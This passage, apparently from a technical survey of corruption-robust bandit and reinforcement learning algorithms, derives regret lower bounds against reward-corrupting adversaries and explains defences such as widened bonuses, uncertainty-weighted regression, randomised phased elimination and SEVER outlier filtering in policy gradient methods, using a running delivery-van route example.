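An online learner still faces this problem, even though it can change its plan as rewards arrive. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear bandits, which are one-step problems whose rewards are linear in d features. Against a strong adversary with total corruption C, any algorithm can suffer regret of order dC, even if the learner knows C and has only d actions.

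*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof for K separate actions, where K takes the place of d. In each of K possible environments, a different action gives a fixed reward g, and all the others give 0. Whenever the learner takes the rewarding action, the adversary changes the reward to 0, which uses g of its budget C, so it can hide the rewarding action C/g times.

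With K = 100, C = 100 and g = 0.5, the adversary can hide the rewarding action 200 times. In the first 10,000 rounds, the learner chooses at least 50 of the actions no more than 200 times each. If one of these is the rewarding action, the learner has seen only zeros. At least 9,800 of its choices were wrong, and each lost 0.5 in reward, so its regret is at least 4,900. In general, the regret is at least about KC/2. A smaller g reduces the loss from each mistake, but it also lets the adversary hide the action proportionally more times.

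*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) extends the argument to MDPs with four states and d actions. The learner must find the best action separately at each stage of the episode, in effect solving about H bandit problems. At each stage, the proof counts the regret over the first dC/2 visits to the state where the choice matters.

### Lost reward and the final policy

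These online bounds are on regret, while the offline bound is on the suboptimality of the policy that the learner outputs. A learner can have large regret and still output a good policy. In the example with g = 0.5, suppose the run has 100,000 rounds. A learner that takes the actions in turn exhausts the adversary's budget and sees a true reward by round 20,100, so it can choose the best action from then on. Its regret is still at least 4,900, but its final policy is optimal.

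If the rewarding action earns 0.099 instead, the adversary can hide its reward 1,010 times. In 100,000 rounds, at least two actions are each chosen no more than 1,010 times. A learner that outputs a single action can choose only one of these two, and the other may be the one that has the reward. The final policy is then suboptimal by 0.099, even though the learner controlled every choice. The same attack works when rewards are 0 or 1 and the number of changes is limited, because the adversary only has to change the rewards of 1.

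A regret lower bound therefore implies a lower bound on the final policy's error only if the adversary can keep deceiving the learner until the last round. In this construction, it can if the best action's advantage is at most about Kε, where ε = C/T is the average corruption per round. Here ε is 0.001 and Kε is 0.1, the same as the possible shift in the offline example. As long as the learner sees only zeros, adapting its actions gives it no advantage over choosing them in advance.

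The conclusion changes little if the false rewards count as real, as they might when an advertiser earns money from a fake click. Bogunovic and colleagues note that including the corruption in the reward changes the regret by at most order C, so the added regret of order dC remains when d is large.

The factor of d therefore appears both in offline learning and in online learning against a strong adversary. Control over data collection helps by preventing very uneven coverage. If the van firm divided its trips evenly, at most 2 per cent of the back-road records could be false, rather than 20 per cent. In a problem with d pairs, even the most balanced dataset allows a fraction dε of a pair's records to be false, and a dataset that someone else collected can allow a far larger fraction.

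How small the remaining error can be made under uneven coverage is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for this case that contain √ε instead of ε, which is about 0.03 instead of 0.001 in the first example. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also has √ε in its guarantee. It notes that the known lower bounds, which are linear in ε, hold under uniform coverage, and leaves open whether weaker coverage makes a larger error unavoidable.

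### Why random actions help only against a weak adversary

If the learner takes the rewarding action in randomly chosen rounds, a strong adversary erases the reward in those rounds and uses none of its corruption budget in the others. Randomising changes the order of the actions but not the amount of corruption needed to hide the reward.

To hide a reward of 0.099, a weak adversary uses 0.099 of its budget in every round, whether or not the learner takes the action with that reward. With a budget C∞ of 100, it can do this for only 1,010 rounds. A learner that chooses evenly among 100 actions takes that action about ten times in that period, and sees the true reward every time after that. The attack adds about 1,010 × 0.099 = 100 to the regret, which is C∞ without the factor of K. Wang and colleagues report the same separation for bandits in general, with extra regret of order KC against a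 strong adversary and C∞ against a weak one.

If the learner takes the 100 actions in a fixed order, a weak adversary can corrupt only the rounds when the rewarding action is due. Its budget of 100 then covers 1,010 of that action's turns, more than the 1,000 that occur in the whole run of 100,000 rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm for linear bandits can suffer regret of order dC∞ against a weak adversary, while the best randomised algorithms reduce this to √d·C∞. The √d factor comes from actions sharing features, since it disappears when the actions are separate.

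Di and Gu show that a learner can keep the extra regret from corruption to order dC, up to logarithmic factors, even when the true reward vector changes every round and the adversary is strong.

Offline, the factor of d could also disappear if the adversary had to commit in advance. If it had to choose 100 of the 100,000 records before anyone knew which pairs they would contain, only about one would belong to the rare pair, and that pair's average reward would move by about 0.001. Someone who edits a finished dataset does not face this restriction, because the actions are already in the records.

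### Sample complexity with a floor

With enough samples, a learner can reach any positive suboptimality target on clean data, but only targets above the error floor when a constant fraction of the data is corrupted.

For linear bandits with a strong adversary, the best possible regret is of order d√T + dC. If C = εT, dividing by T gives an average suboptimality of

d/√T + dε.

The sampling term d/√T shrinks with more data, but the corruption term dε does not. They are equal when T = 1/ε². The error at that point is 2dε, so further data can at most halve it.

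With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are both 0.2 at T = 10,000, so the total error is 0.4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error falls to 0.3 with 40,000 rounds and to 0.22 with a million, but it never goes below 0.2, the value of the corruption term. Once that term is the larger one, reducing the corruption lowers the error more than collecting extra data does. Even at T = 10,000, where the terms are equal, doubling the number of rounds lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.34, while halving ε lowers it to 0.3.

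For a target error α above dε, setting the expression equal to α gives

T = (d/(α − dε))².

Guaranteeing an error of 0.3 takes 40,000 rounds on corrupted data, compared with about 4,400 on clean data. Guaranteeing 0.21 takes four million, compared with about 9,100. No number of rounds on corrupted data is enough to guarantee 0.2.

The point at which the error floor dominates depends on the problem and the adversary. The last column below uses d = K = 20 and ε = 0.01, with C or C∞ equal to εT.

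| Problem and adversary | Sampling term | Corruption term | Terms equal at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K separate actions, strong | √(K/T) | Kε | T = 1/(Kε²) | 500 |
| Linear bandit, strong | d/√T | dε | T = 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Linear bandit, weak | d/√T | √d·ε | T = d/ε² | 200,000 |

With separate actions, the learner reaches the floor sooner because its sampling error is smaller, but the floor is the same as in the linear bandit with a strong adversary. Against a weak adversary, the floor in the example is only about 0.045, so more data keeps reducing the error for much longer.

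A one-step offline problem with an evenly spread dataset follows the same pattern as the separate actions. Each of the SA pairs has N/(SA) records, so the sampling error of its average reward is about √(SA/N). This equals the possible shift, SAε, when N = 1/(SAε²). In the example with 100 pairs and ε = 0.001, the two are equal at 10,000 transitions, or 100 records per pair. The other 90,000 transitions in that dataset reduce the sampling error but leave the possible shift at 0.1.

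If the adversary has a fixed total budget C instead of a fixed share of the data, the error from corruption shrinks toward zero as T grows. With d = 20 and C = 100, the corruption term dC/T falls from 0.2 after 10,000 rounds to 0.002 after a million. The corruption delays learning until T is about C², after which the sampling term is larger than the corruption term.

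## Exploring when some of the feedback is false

Against a strong adversary, no online learner can avoid extra regret of order dC, where C is the total corruption, but a standard learner can incur far more. A standard learner uses past rewards to decide which data to collect next, so a few false rewards can stop it from collecting the true ones that would correct them. The methods below all assume the learner knows an upper bound on the corruption.

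### How a few false rewards mislead an optimistic learner

We can treat the van firm's choice of route as a one-step problem repeated on T = 10,000 mornings. The average reward is 0.8 on the highway and 0.9 on the back road. An optimistic learner takes the route with the highest total of observed average reward and bonus. A common bonus for a route after n trips on it is √(2 ln T / n), which is about 4.3/√n here.

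Suppose the adversary changes the reward to 0 whenever the van takes the back road. After 26 trips, the back road's average is 0 and its bonus is 0.842. The highway's average is 0.8, and its bonus is still 0.043 after 10,000 trips, so its total never falls below 0.843. The learner therefore takes the back road 26 times and the highway on the other 9,974 mornings, and its regret is about 997. On clean data, the back road's total would stay above 0.9. The learner would stop taking the highway after about 1,840 trips, when the highway's bonus fell below 0.1, and the learner's regret would be about 184.

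The proof that optimism works requires each estimate to be at least as high as the true value. The bonus is large enough to cover bad luck, but not 26 false zeros in a row, so the back road's estimate falls below its true value of 0.9. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corruption in the first episodes therefore does lasting damage, because standard algorithms rely on those episodes for exploration.

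### Why sampling evenly fails over several steps

A well-known remedy for bandits is action elimination. The learner keeps every action that might still be the best, given its confidence intervals, and picks among them uniformly at random. With A actions, each surviving action gets at least 1/A of the rounds, so the learner keeps collecting true rewards for it, which dilute the false ones.

In a problem with several steps, this remedy can lead to regret that is exponential in the horizon H, even on clean data. Lykouris and colleagues prove this with a combination lock, a chain of H states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the others lead to a dead end. The only reward is 1, for the correct action in the last state.

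They compare the lock with a second environment that has the same transitions but no reward at the end. Every action is optimal there, so a valid elimination rule must keep them all. Until the learner plays the full combination, it gets the same data from both environments, so it can't eliminate any actions in the real lock either. While it keeps all the actions, it plays the full combination with probability A^(−H) per episode.

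The proof requires the elimination rule to be valid with probability at least 1/2 throughout the run. Over K episodes, the chance of ever playing the combination is at most K·A^(−H), which is at most 1/4 if K ≤ A^H/4. So with probability at least 1/4, the learner has neither eliminated anything nor found the combination. Its expected loss is at least 1/2 in each such episode, so its total regret is at least K/8. With 10 actions and 10 steps, this bound holds for up to 2.5 billion episodes, although the lock has only 11 states.

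An optimistic learner avoids this trap because its bonuses lead it back to states it has rarely visited. Once it knows the first correct action, it uses that action to reach the second state and tries the alternatives there. Lykouris and colleagues combine optimism and elimination in a layered algorithm that handles an unknown amount of corruption. If the learner knows a bound on the corruption, it can use an ordinary optimistic algorithm and change only the bonus.

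### Widening the bonus

Suppose the adversary corrupts at most C episodes. An episode visits a state-action pair at most H times, so at most CH of the pair's n visits give false feedback. Each of those visits moves the estimated value by at most H/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add CH²/n to the usual bonus of UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for tabular problems. The larger bonus restores the guarantee that estimates are not too low.

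The extra bonus shrinks as 1/n, which is much faster than the usual 1/√n. Over n visits to one pair, the usual bonuses add up to about 2√n, but the extra ones add up to CH²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about CH² ln n. Summing over all SA pairs gives a cost of order SA·C, apart from logarithms and powers of H. Wei and colleagues state the resulting regret as

√(SAT) + S²A + SA·C,

again without logarithms and powers of H. The corruption adds to the clean regret instead of multiplying it.

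In the van example, the learner needs an extra bonus of 26/n to handle an adversary that can falsify 26 rewards. After the 26 false zeros, the back road's average is 0.9 − 23.4/n, so the extra bonus keeps the road's optimistic estimate above 0.9 and the learner keeps going back. The learner takes the highway about 2,330 times at most, for a regret of about 233. When no rewards are falsified, the extra bonus adds about 49 to the regret, because the learner also has to test the highway for longer.

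No algorithm can do much better in the tabular setting. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound of order √(SAT) + SA·C for learners that know C. The published version, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), also gives an algorithm, CR-MVP, whose regret has the same form as the widened UCBVI's but depends on H only through logarithms.

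The corruption term is no larger than √(SAT) when C is at most √(T/(SA)). With 100 state-action pairs and a million episodes, the learner can allow for 100 corrupted episodes without changing the order of its regret. The guarantee does not apply if the adversary corrupts more episodes than the learner allowed for.

### Why a wider bonus is not enough for regression

When actions share features, the learner estimates their values by regression, and a wider exploration bonus protects it less well against false feedback. For linear MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues obtain regret of order d^1.5·√T + C√(dT), so the amount of corruption, C, multiplies √T.

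Wei and colleagues show that the difficulty comes from least squares itself. In their example, the learner chooses between x and −x in each round, and the expected reward is w times the chosen number. The true w is 1, so the positive number is always better. The choice is between 1 and −1 in the first 100 rounds, and between 0.1 and −0.1 after that. The adversary reverses the sign of the first 100 rewards, for a total corruption of 200.

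Least squares estimates w from the sum of x times the reward. Each false round adds −1 to this sum, and each later true round adds only 0.01. The estimate stays negative for another 10,000 rounds, so the learner keeps choosing the negative number. If T = 10,000, the learner loses 2 in almost all of the first 100 rounds and 0.2 in each later one, so its regret is about 2,180.

Widening the confidence interval for w doesn't help, because it raises the optimistic values of the actions 0.1 and −0.1 by the same amount, so the learner still follows the sign of its estimate. Wei and colleagues choose the size of the later actions based on C and T, and prove that this kind of algorithm can have regret of order √(CT), even if it is given C.

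In a tabular problem, a true and a false reward for the same state-action pair count equally. Here a false reward counts a hundred times as much as a later true one because its action was ten times as large. A robust learner has to limit this imbalance by controlling which actions it samples or changing how much each sample counts.

### Eliminating actions in phases

If the same actions are available in every round, the learner can plan its samples so that no single sample has too much influence. Liu and colleagues do this for linear bandits. A bandit has only one step, so the combination lock is not a problem and elimination is safe.

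Their algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each phase, it computes a G-optimal design, which is a probability distribution over the surviving actions. Let G be the average of aaᵀ over actions a drawn from this distribution. The design ensures that aᵀG⁻¹a is at most d for every surviving action a, so the learner can predict all their rewards about equally well.

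The learner draws every action in the phase independently from this distribution. After m rounds, it estimates the reward vector as the average of G⁻¹a_t·r_t. It then eliminates each action whose estimated reward is below the highest by more than a threshold of order

√(d/m) + Z/m,

apart from logarithms. The first term allows for chance and the second for corruption. The learner sets Z to dC for a strong adversary or to √d·C∞ for a weak one, where C∞ counts the largest change planned for any action in each round.

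These values of Z follow from how much a single reward can move the estimate. If the adversary changes the reward in round t by 1, the estimate for action a moves by aᵀG⁻¹a_t/m. For a G-optimal design, aᵀG⁻¹a_t can be as large as d, but its root mean square over random draws of a_t is at most √d. A strong adversary can wait for the most influential draws, so it can move the estimate by dC/m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so it gets only the average influence and moves the estimate by about √d·C∞/m.

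An action that survives a phase of m rounds is suboptimal by at most about the threshold. The next phase has 2m rounds, so the learner loses at most about √(dm) + Z during that phase. There are about log₂T phases, and the total regret is of order d√T + Z, up to logarithmic factors.

The smaller loss against a weak adversary depends on the learner drawing its actions at random, because an adversary that can predict their order can save its budget for the most influential rounds. Earlier elimination algorithms, including the one by Bogunovic and colleagues, specify how often to take each action but not in what order, so deterministic versions lose this advantage.

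### Weighting samples by their uncertainty

Phased elimination requires a fixed set of actions. In a contextual bandit, the available actions change from round to round, so the learner cannot always repeat an action when its design requires it. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead use CW-OFUL, an optimistic algorithm whose weighted regression gives less weight to the samples that could do the most damage.

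In round i, the chosen action has feature vector x_i, and the observed reward is ⟨θ*,x_i⟩ plus noise and the corruption c_i, where θ* is the true reward vector. An action with feature vector x has uncertainty u = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), where Λ is built from the past x_i. As in the algorithm for linear MDPs, the action's bonus is βu. The confidence radius β bounds the error in the whole estimate of θ*, so the error in the action's predicted reward is at most βu.

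For ordinary least squares, noise contributes about √d to β. The false rewards contribute the length of Σx_ic_i measured with Λ⁻¹. Write the past actions as the rows of a matrix X and the corruptions as a vector c. The square of this length is

cᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀc.

The matrix between cᵀ and c has no eigenvalue above 1, so the expression is at most cᵀc = Σc_i². If each change is at most 1, that sum is at most C, so corruption adds at most √C to the radius. It can add nearly that much if the learner takes the same action C times and the adversary changes the reward by 1 each time.

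The uncertainties of the chosen actions add up to at most about √(dT), and the regret is at most about twice the radius times this sum. For ordinary least squares, this gives a regret bound of order d√T + √(dCT). The second term depends on C and T in the same way as the lower bound from Wei and colleagues' example.

He and colleagues give each sample the weight

w_i = min(1, α/u_i),

where α is a threshold and u_i is the uncertainty when the learner takes the action. They also use these weights in Λ. A sample with uncertainty below α keeps its full weight, and one with ten times that uncertainty gets a tenth of it. The weights do not depend on whether a reward looks suspicious, so the learner never has to identify the false ones.

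With the weights, the corruption contributes at most Σ|c_i|w_iu_i to the radius, because later data can only reduce the uncertainty of an earlier action. The weights are defined so that w_iu_i is at most α, so the contribution is at most αC. He and colleagues choose α of order √d/C, which makes this bound about √d, the same order as the noise's contribution.

The learner pays for this with slower learning about uncertain actions. Samples with full weight still have uncertainties that add up to about √(dT). If a sample has a lower weight, w = α/u, and therefore u = wu²/α. The sum of wu² over all rounds is at most of order d, apart from logarithms, for the same reason that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows only like ln n. The uncertainties of the down-weighted samples thus add up to about d/α, or √d·C. Multiplying both sums by a radius of order √d gives

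d√T + dC,

which matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

With d = 20, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the corruption term is about 141,000 for ordinary least squares and 20,000 for the weighted version, ignoring constants. The clean term d√T is also 20,000, so corruption of this size only doubles the weighted version's bound.

The weights also help in the example with reversed signs. With α = 1/200, the first false reward gets a weight of 0.005. Later true rewards get weights of about 0.06 to 0.07, because their actions are smaller and less uncertain. A false reward then counts about ten times as much as a true one, instead of a hundred times. The estimate becomes positive after about 830 true rewards instead of 10,000, and the regret falls from about 2,180 to about 360.

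If the best action is always better than the others by at least Δ, He and colleagues prove regret of order d²/Δ + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their method is known to do worse than specialized algorithms when every reward is slightly wrong. If each reward may be off by η, C = ηT and the corruption term becomes dηT, while algorithms designed for this case achieve √d·ηT. He and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can be optimal for both problems.

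### From linear bandits to nonlinear MDPs

Ye and colleagues extend the weights to episodes with many steps and to values that are not linear in known features. Their algorithm, CR-LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a function to predict the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then adds a bonus for uncertainty and caps the result. A false reward or a false next state changes the number that the function is fitted to predict, so the same weights protect against both.

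Without linear features, the learner needs another way to measure uncertainty. Ye and colleagues take functions that remain plausible given the past data and compare how much such a function differs from the best fit at a new state-action pair with how much it differs on past pairs. If it is close to the best fit on past pairs but far from it at the new one, the uncertainty there is high and the sample gets a low weight.

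The regret bound of Ye and colleagues depends on the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of points in which the function's value at each point cannot be determined from its values at the earlier points. For linear functions of d features, it is about d. The proof for linear bandits relies on a linear function still being linear after it is divided by a weight, which is not true of most other function classes. Ye and colleagues instead group the samples by uncertainty, so that the weights within each group are similar and nearly cancel.

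For a linear MDP, the result is regret of order

√(H²d³T) + dHC

when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The first term is larger than the best clean rate by a factor of √d. This factor arises because the learner estimates the value of the next state from the same data that it uses for the current step, so the proof has to cover every value function it might produce.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* extends the weighting to learners that estimate the transition probabilities directly. Its algorithm, CR-OMLE, maximises a weighted likelihood and assumes the rewards are known in advance.

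### When the true rewards also change

Regression assumes that the true rewards come from one fixed vector. In an adversarial linear bandit, the true reward vector may change every round, so old samples may no longer describe the current problem. The usual algorithms for this setting use importance weighting, which lets a strong adversary do great damage by corrupting the rewards of rarely chosen actions.

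Liu and colleagues limited this damage with a sampling method that keeps the importance weights from growing too large. Their regret against a strong adversary is of order √(d³T) + dC, where the clean term is too high by a factor of √d. Di and Gu later removed this factor, giving regret of order d√T + dC. With d = 20 and a million rounds, the clean term falls from about 89,000 to 20,000, ignoring constants.

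The CRW-FTRL algorithm gives each action a radius that limits how far corruption can move its estimated reward. These radii replace the inverse sampling probabilities, so a false reward for a rarely chosen action no longer has an outsized effect. In each round, the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions by balancing their estimated past rewards against a penalty that depends on the radii. The radii never decrease, and part of the penalty offsets the errors that corruption may have caused so far.

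For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC. Di and Gu cover a continuous set of actions with a fine grid, whose number of points is exponential in d. Because the regret depends on K only through log K, the grid increases it little, but it makes the computation impractical.

### Which algorithms are practical to run

The following bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the first also omits powers of H. C is the number of corrupted episodes or the total amount of corruption, depending on the setting.

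| Algorithm | Setting | Regret with known C | Computationally efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI with a wider bonus (Lykouris and colleagues) | Tabular MDP | √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C | Yes |
| Randomised phased elimination (Liu and colleagues) | Linear bandit, fixed actions | d√T + dC, or d√T + √d·C∞ | Yes, if the learner can list the actions |
| CW-OFUL (He and colleagues) | Linear contextual bandit | d√T + dC | Yes |
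| CR-LSVI-UCB (Ye and colleagues) | Linear MDP | √(H²d³T) + dHC | Yes, if it can solve the weighted regression |
| CRW-FTRL (Di and Gu) | Linear bandit, changing rewards | d√T + dC | Not for general action sets |

Before uncertainty weighting, Wei and colleagues had found algorithms for linear contextual bandits and linear MDPs in which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying √T, but they are not computationally efficient. The one for contextual bandits has to search the intersection of exponentially many sets. Its regret is d^4.5·√T + d⁴C, so with d = 20 the corruption term is 8,000 times that of CW-OFUL. The weights of He and colleagues reduced the corruption term and also made the computation efficient, since each update is an ordinary weighted regression with an explicit solution.

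For adversarial linear bandits with general action sets, an efficient algorithm that reaches d√T + dC is still an open problem.

### When transitions change in every episode

All these guarantees become vacuous if C grows in proportion to T, which happens even if the adversary interferes at only one step of every episode. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies a related problem in which such interference need not cause linear regret. An adversary controls the transitions at a fixed set of Λ steps in each episode, while the other transitions follow fixed probabilities. The losses, which replace rewards, may change at every step.

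The altered transitions and losses are real in this problem, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy for the episodes that actually took place. That policy may use the whole history of an episode, because the current state may no longer contain all the information it needs. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the regret is of order

H√(T(SA)^(Λ+1)).

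The exponent comes from how the algorithm tracks the adversary's choices. For each adversarial step so far, it records the state, action and next state, and it treats each combination of these records as a separate case. If the adversary's choices allow a given case, the probability of reaching a state in that case depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions. This probability therefore stays the same across episodes, so the learner can estimate it.

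With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, one adversarial step gives a regret bound of about 1,000√T over T episodes, and each additional consecutive adversarial step multiplies the bound by 10. Each episode adds at most 10 to the regret, so with one adversarial step the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 10,000 episodes. If the learner does not know which steps are adversarial, Schlisselberg and colleagues still guarantee sublinear regret, but their bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

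If every transition is adversarial, regret must grow exponentially with H. Wang and others (2026), whom Schlisselberg and colleagues cite, prove that the best possible regret rate against policies that use the history is √((SA)^H·T). In the example, this rate is 10^10·√T, which exceeds the largest possible loss until T reaches about 10^18.

Like guarantees for other adversarial MDPs, this one does not help a learner whose data are false, because a policy with low regret in the altered problem may do badly once the interference stops.

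## Policy gradient methods that keep collecting fresh data

An optimistic learner averages each new reward with all the old ones, so early false rewards can mislead it for a long time. A policy gradient method improves its policy in many small steps and collects new episodes for each step. Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach limits the damage even when a strong adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of all episodes. They also give a version that tolerates false rewards of any size.

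### The natural policy gradient loop

Natural policy gradient adjusts the parameter vector θ of a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θᵀφ(s,a)), where φ is the feature map. The problem has a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon. The theory requires the action values of every policy to be linear in φ, as they are in a linear MDP.

For each update, the learner runs M episodes. Each episode starts from a state-action pair drawn from a fixed reset distribution ν and follows the current policy, stopping after each step with probability 1−γ. The learner records the pair at which it stopped, then continues from there under the same stopping rule and adds up the rewards. A reward t steps ahead enters the sum with probability γ^t, its discount weight, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the recorded pair's action value.

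The learner fits a vector w of length at most W to these M estimates by least squares, then adds ηw to θ, where η is the step size. This update multiplies each action's probability by exp(η·wᵀφ(s,a)) before rescaling, so the policy shifts towards actions with higher fitted values.

Suppose the van's choice of route is a one-step problem, and the reset distribution sends the van down each route on half the mornings. The fitted values are 0.8 for the highway and 0.9 for the back road. With η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the back road by e^0.1, or about 1.1. Starting from even odds, the policy takes the back road with probability 0.95 after 30 updates.

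If the adversary changes every back-road reward to 0 during one update, the odds of the back road fall by a factor of e^0.8. The next update uses none of those rewards, and eight clean updates reverse the drop. An optimistic learner could abandon the back road after 26 false zeros, but here the reset distribution keeps sending the van there. These forced trips reduce the reward collected during training. The guarantees below don't count that loss because they bound only the suboptimality of the final policy, which is drawn at random from the policies in the loop.

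### From regression error to suboptimality

The regret lemma says that the average suboptimality of the policies over J updates is at most

(W/(1−γ))·√(2 ln A / J) + (1/J)·Σ_j √(4Aκe_j/(1−γ)³),

where e_j is the mean squared error of the action values fitted in update j. The term with √(1/J) is the cost of moving in small steps, and it vanishes as the number of updates grows. The sum is the cost of moving in wrong directions.

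The learner's regression controls the error on its own data, but the policy's loss depends on the error in the states that the best policy visits. The relative condition number κ relates these two errors, here by comparing ν with a distribution whose states come from the best policy and whose actions are chosen uniformly at random. The factor A appears because the best policy may always choose the same one of the A actions.

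Suppose the adversary corrupts a share ε_j of the episodes in update j, with false rewards between 0 and 1. Each false episode changes the gradient of the average squared error by a bounded amount, so together they change it by at most order ε_j. Because the squared error is convex and w has bounded length, e_j is at most of order ε_j, plus a sampling error of order 1/√M. The order is ε_j instead of ε_j² because the adversary can concentrate the corruption on a rare state-action pair. If a pair makes up 1 per cent of the records and the adversary falsifies all of them, its fitted value can be wrong by 1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.01.

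The lemma takes the square root of e_j, so update j contributes about √ε_j. With ε = 0.01, corrupting 1 per cent of every update gives an average of 0.1. Corrupting 4 per cent of the episodes in a quarter of the updates gives 0.05, and corrupting 1 per cent of the updates completely gives 0.01. The bound is therefore largest when the adversary spreads its budget evenly, and the error floor is of order

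W·√(Aκε/(1−γ)³).

The learner can achieve this without knowing ε. To reduce the rest of the error to α, it needs on the order of 1/α² updates with 1/α⁴ episodes each, or 1/α⁶ episodes in total. An optimistic learner on clean data needs only about 1/α² episodes. At ε = 0.01, there is little reason to aim below α = 0.1, which already takes a million episodes, ignoring constants.

The constants in the bound are large. With γ = 0.9, returns can reach 10, so W may have to be 10. For two actions and κ = 1, the formula then gives an error bound of about 45 at ε = 0.01, although no policy can fall more than 10 short of the optimal return. The rate describes how the error scales with ε, but the guarantee is informative only when ε is much smaller.

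### What the reset distribution provides

The number of features d does not appear in the floor, a property Zhang and colleagues call dimension-free robustness. In a tabular problem, W can grow like √(SA), but they remove W with a separate proof that adds another factor of 1/(1−γ).

This requires κ to be finite and small. The learner must be able to start episodes from a distribution that covers the states the best policy visits, as it might in a simulator. An offline learner needs similar coverage from its dataset. The policy gradient learner collects fresh data by choosing its later actions, but it does not have to find the important states itself.

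The number of actions can still affect the floor. In a one-step problem with K separate actions and an even reset distribution, κ = 1 but A = K, so the floor is of order √(Kε). With K = 20 and ε = 0.01, the floor is about 0.45, compared with the unavoidable Kε = 0.2.

### Removing outliers from the regression

Least squares gives no protection if a false reward can be any real number. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, prove this for temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate the value of a fixed policy. An adversary that can falsify each reward with a positive probability, however small, can make the estimates converge to any values it chooses.

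When the true rewards are bounded, the learner can clip the corrupted ones and keep the √ε rate. Zhang and colleagues also allow unbounded true rewards with finite variance, for which clipping could distort uncorrupted data. Their filtered policy gradient (FPG) keeps the same loop but replaces least squares with SEVER, an outlier-removal procedure introduced in *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018).

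Suppose one update uses 1,000 episodes, half on each route, and every true reward equals its route's average. The adversary multiplies the rewards of ten back-road episodes by −64, so each is recorded as −57.6.

SEVER begins with an ordinary least-squares fit, which gives 0.8 for the highway and −0.27 for the back road. It then computes the gradient of each record's squared error, which measures how strongly and in which direction the record influences the fit. The gradient is zero for highway records. In the back-road coordinate, it is −2.34 for the true back-road records and 114.66 for the false ones.

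SEVER next finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, which is the back-road coordinate here. Each record's score is its squared deviation from the average gradient in that direction. The scores are 0 for highway records, about 5.5 for true back-road records and about 13,100 for false ones. The average score is 134, far above a threshold that allows for ordinary noise, so SEVER draws a random cutoff between 0 and the highest score and removes every record that reaches it. This always removes the ten false records. It removes true ones only if the cutoff is below 5.5, a chance of about 1 in 2,400. The second fit gives 0.8 and 0.9, and the procedure stops.

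If the adversary instead changes the ten rewards to 0, the false records add only about 0.03 to the average score. The normal mix of on-time and late arrivals on the back road adds about 0.08, so the filter may keep the false records. But they lower the fitted value only from 0.9 to 0.882. In general, false records that escape the filter can still do some damage, but much less than records with huge rewards.

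The proof shows that when the average score is above the threshold, the false records account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes at least as many false records as true ones on average. The original guarantee for SEVER holds with probability 9/10, which is too low for a procedure that the learner calls in every update. Zhang and colleagues reworked the analysis to bound the expected error.

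With SEVER, the mean squared error of the fit is of order √ε instead of ε. The regret lemma depends on the square root of this error, so the floor is of order ε^(1/4). The learner again does not need to know ε.

### Exploring without a reset distribution

Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on a good reset distribution by using a policy cover, a growing collection of earlier policies. In each round, the learner estimates which feature directions these policies have visited and adds a reward bonus for the others. It then runs the policy gradient loop from the states and actions that the collection reaches, and adds the resulting policy to the collection.

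The suboptimality bound is d²·ε^(1/7), even when the false rewards are bounded. Apart from a smaller term, it comes from an expression of the form

α + d²ε/α⁶,

where α is a target error that determines the bonuses and the number of rounds. A smaller target requires more rounds, of order d/α³, and more accurate estimates of what the cover has visited. The adversary can then spoil more rounds with the same share of false episodes. Setting α = ε^(1/7) makes α and ε/α⁶ equal, so the learner has to know ε to choose its settings.

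The following rates ignore constants, logarithms and all other factors, including κ.

| Method | False rewards | Reset distribution with finite κ? | Error floor | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | Bounded | Required | √ε | 0.10 |
| Filtered policy gradient | Unbounded | Required | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Policy cover, known ε | Bounded | Not required | d²·ε^(1/7) | 0.52·d² |
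| Lower bound for any method | Either | Holds with or without | ε | 0.01 |

With 20 features, d²·ε^(1/7) is about 207 at ε = 0.01. It falls below 1 only when ε is less than 20^(−14), or about one episode in 10^18.

### Experiments on simulated robots

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six MuJoCo tasks, in which a program controls a simulated body such as a running cheetah or a humanoid. They compared it with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a widely used relative of natural policy gradient. The adversary corrupted 1 per cent of episodes by flipping the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor between 1 and 64. The researchers chose the most damaging factor for each algorithm and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

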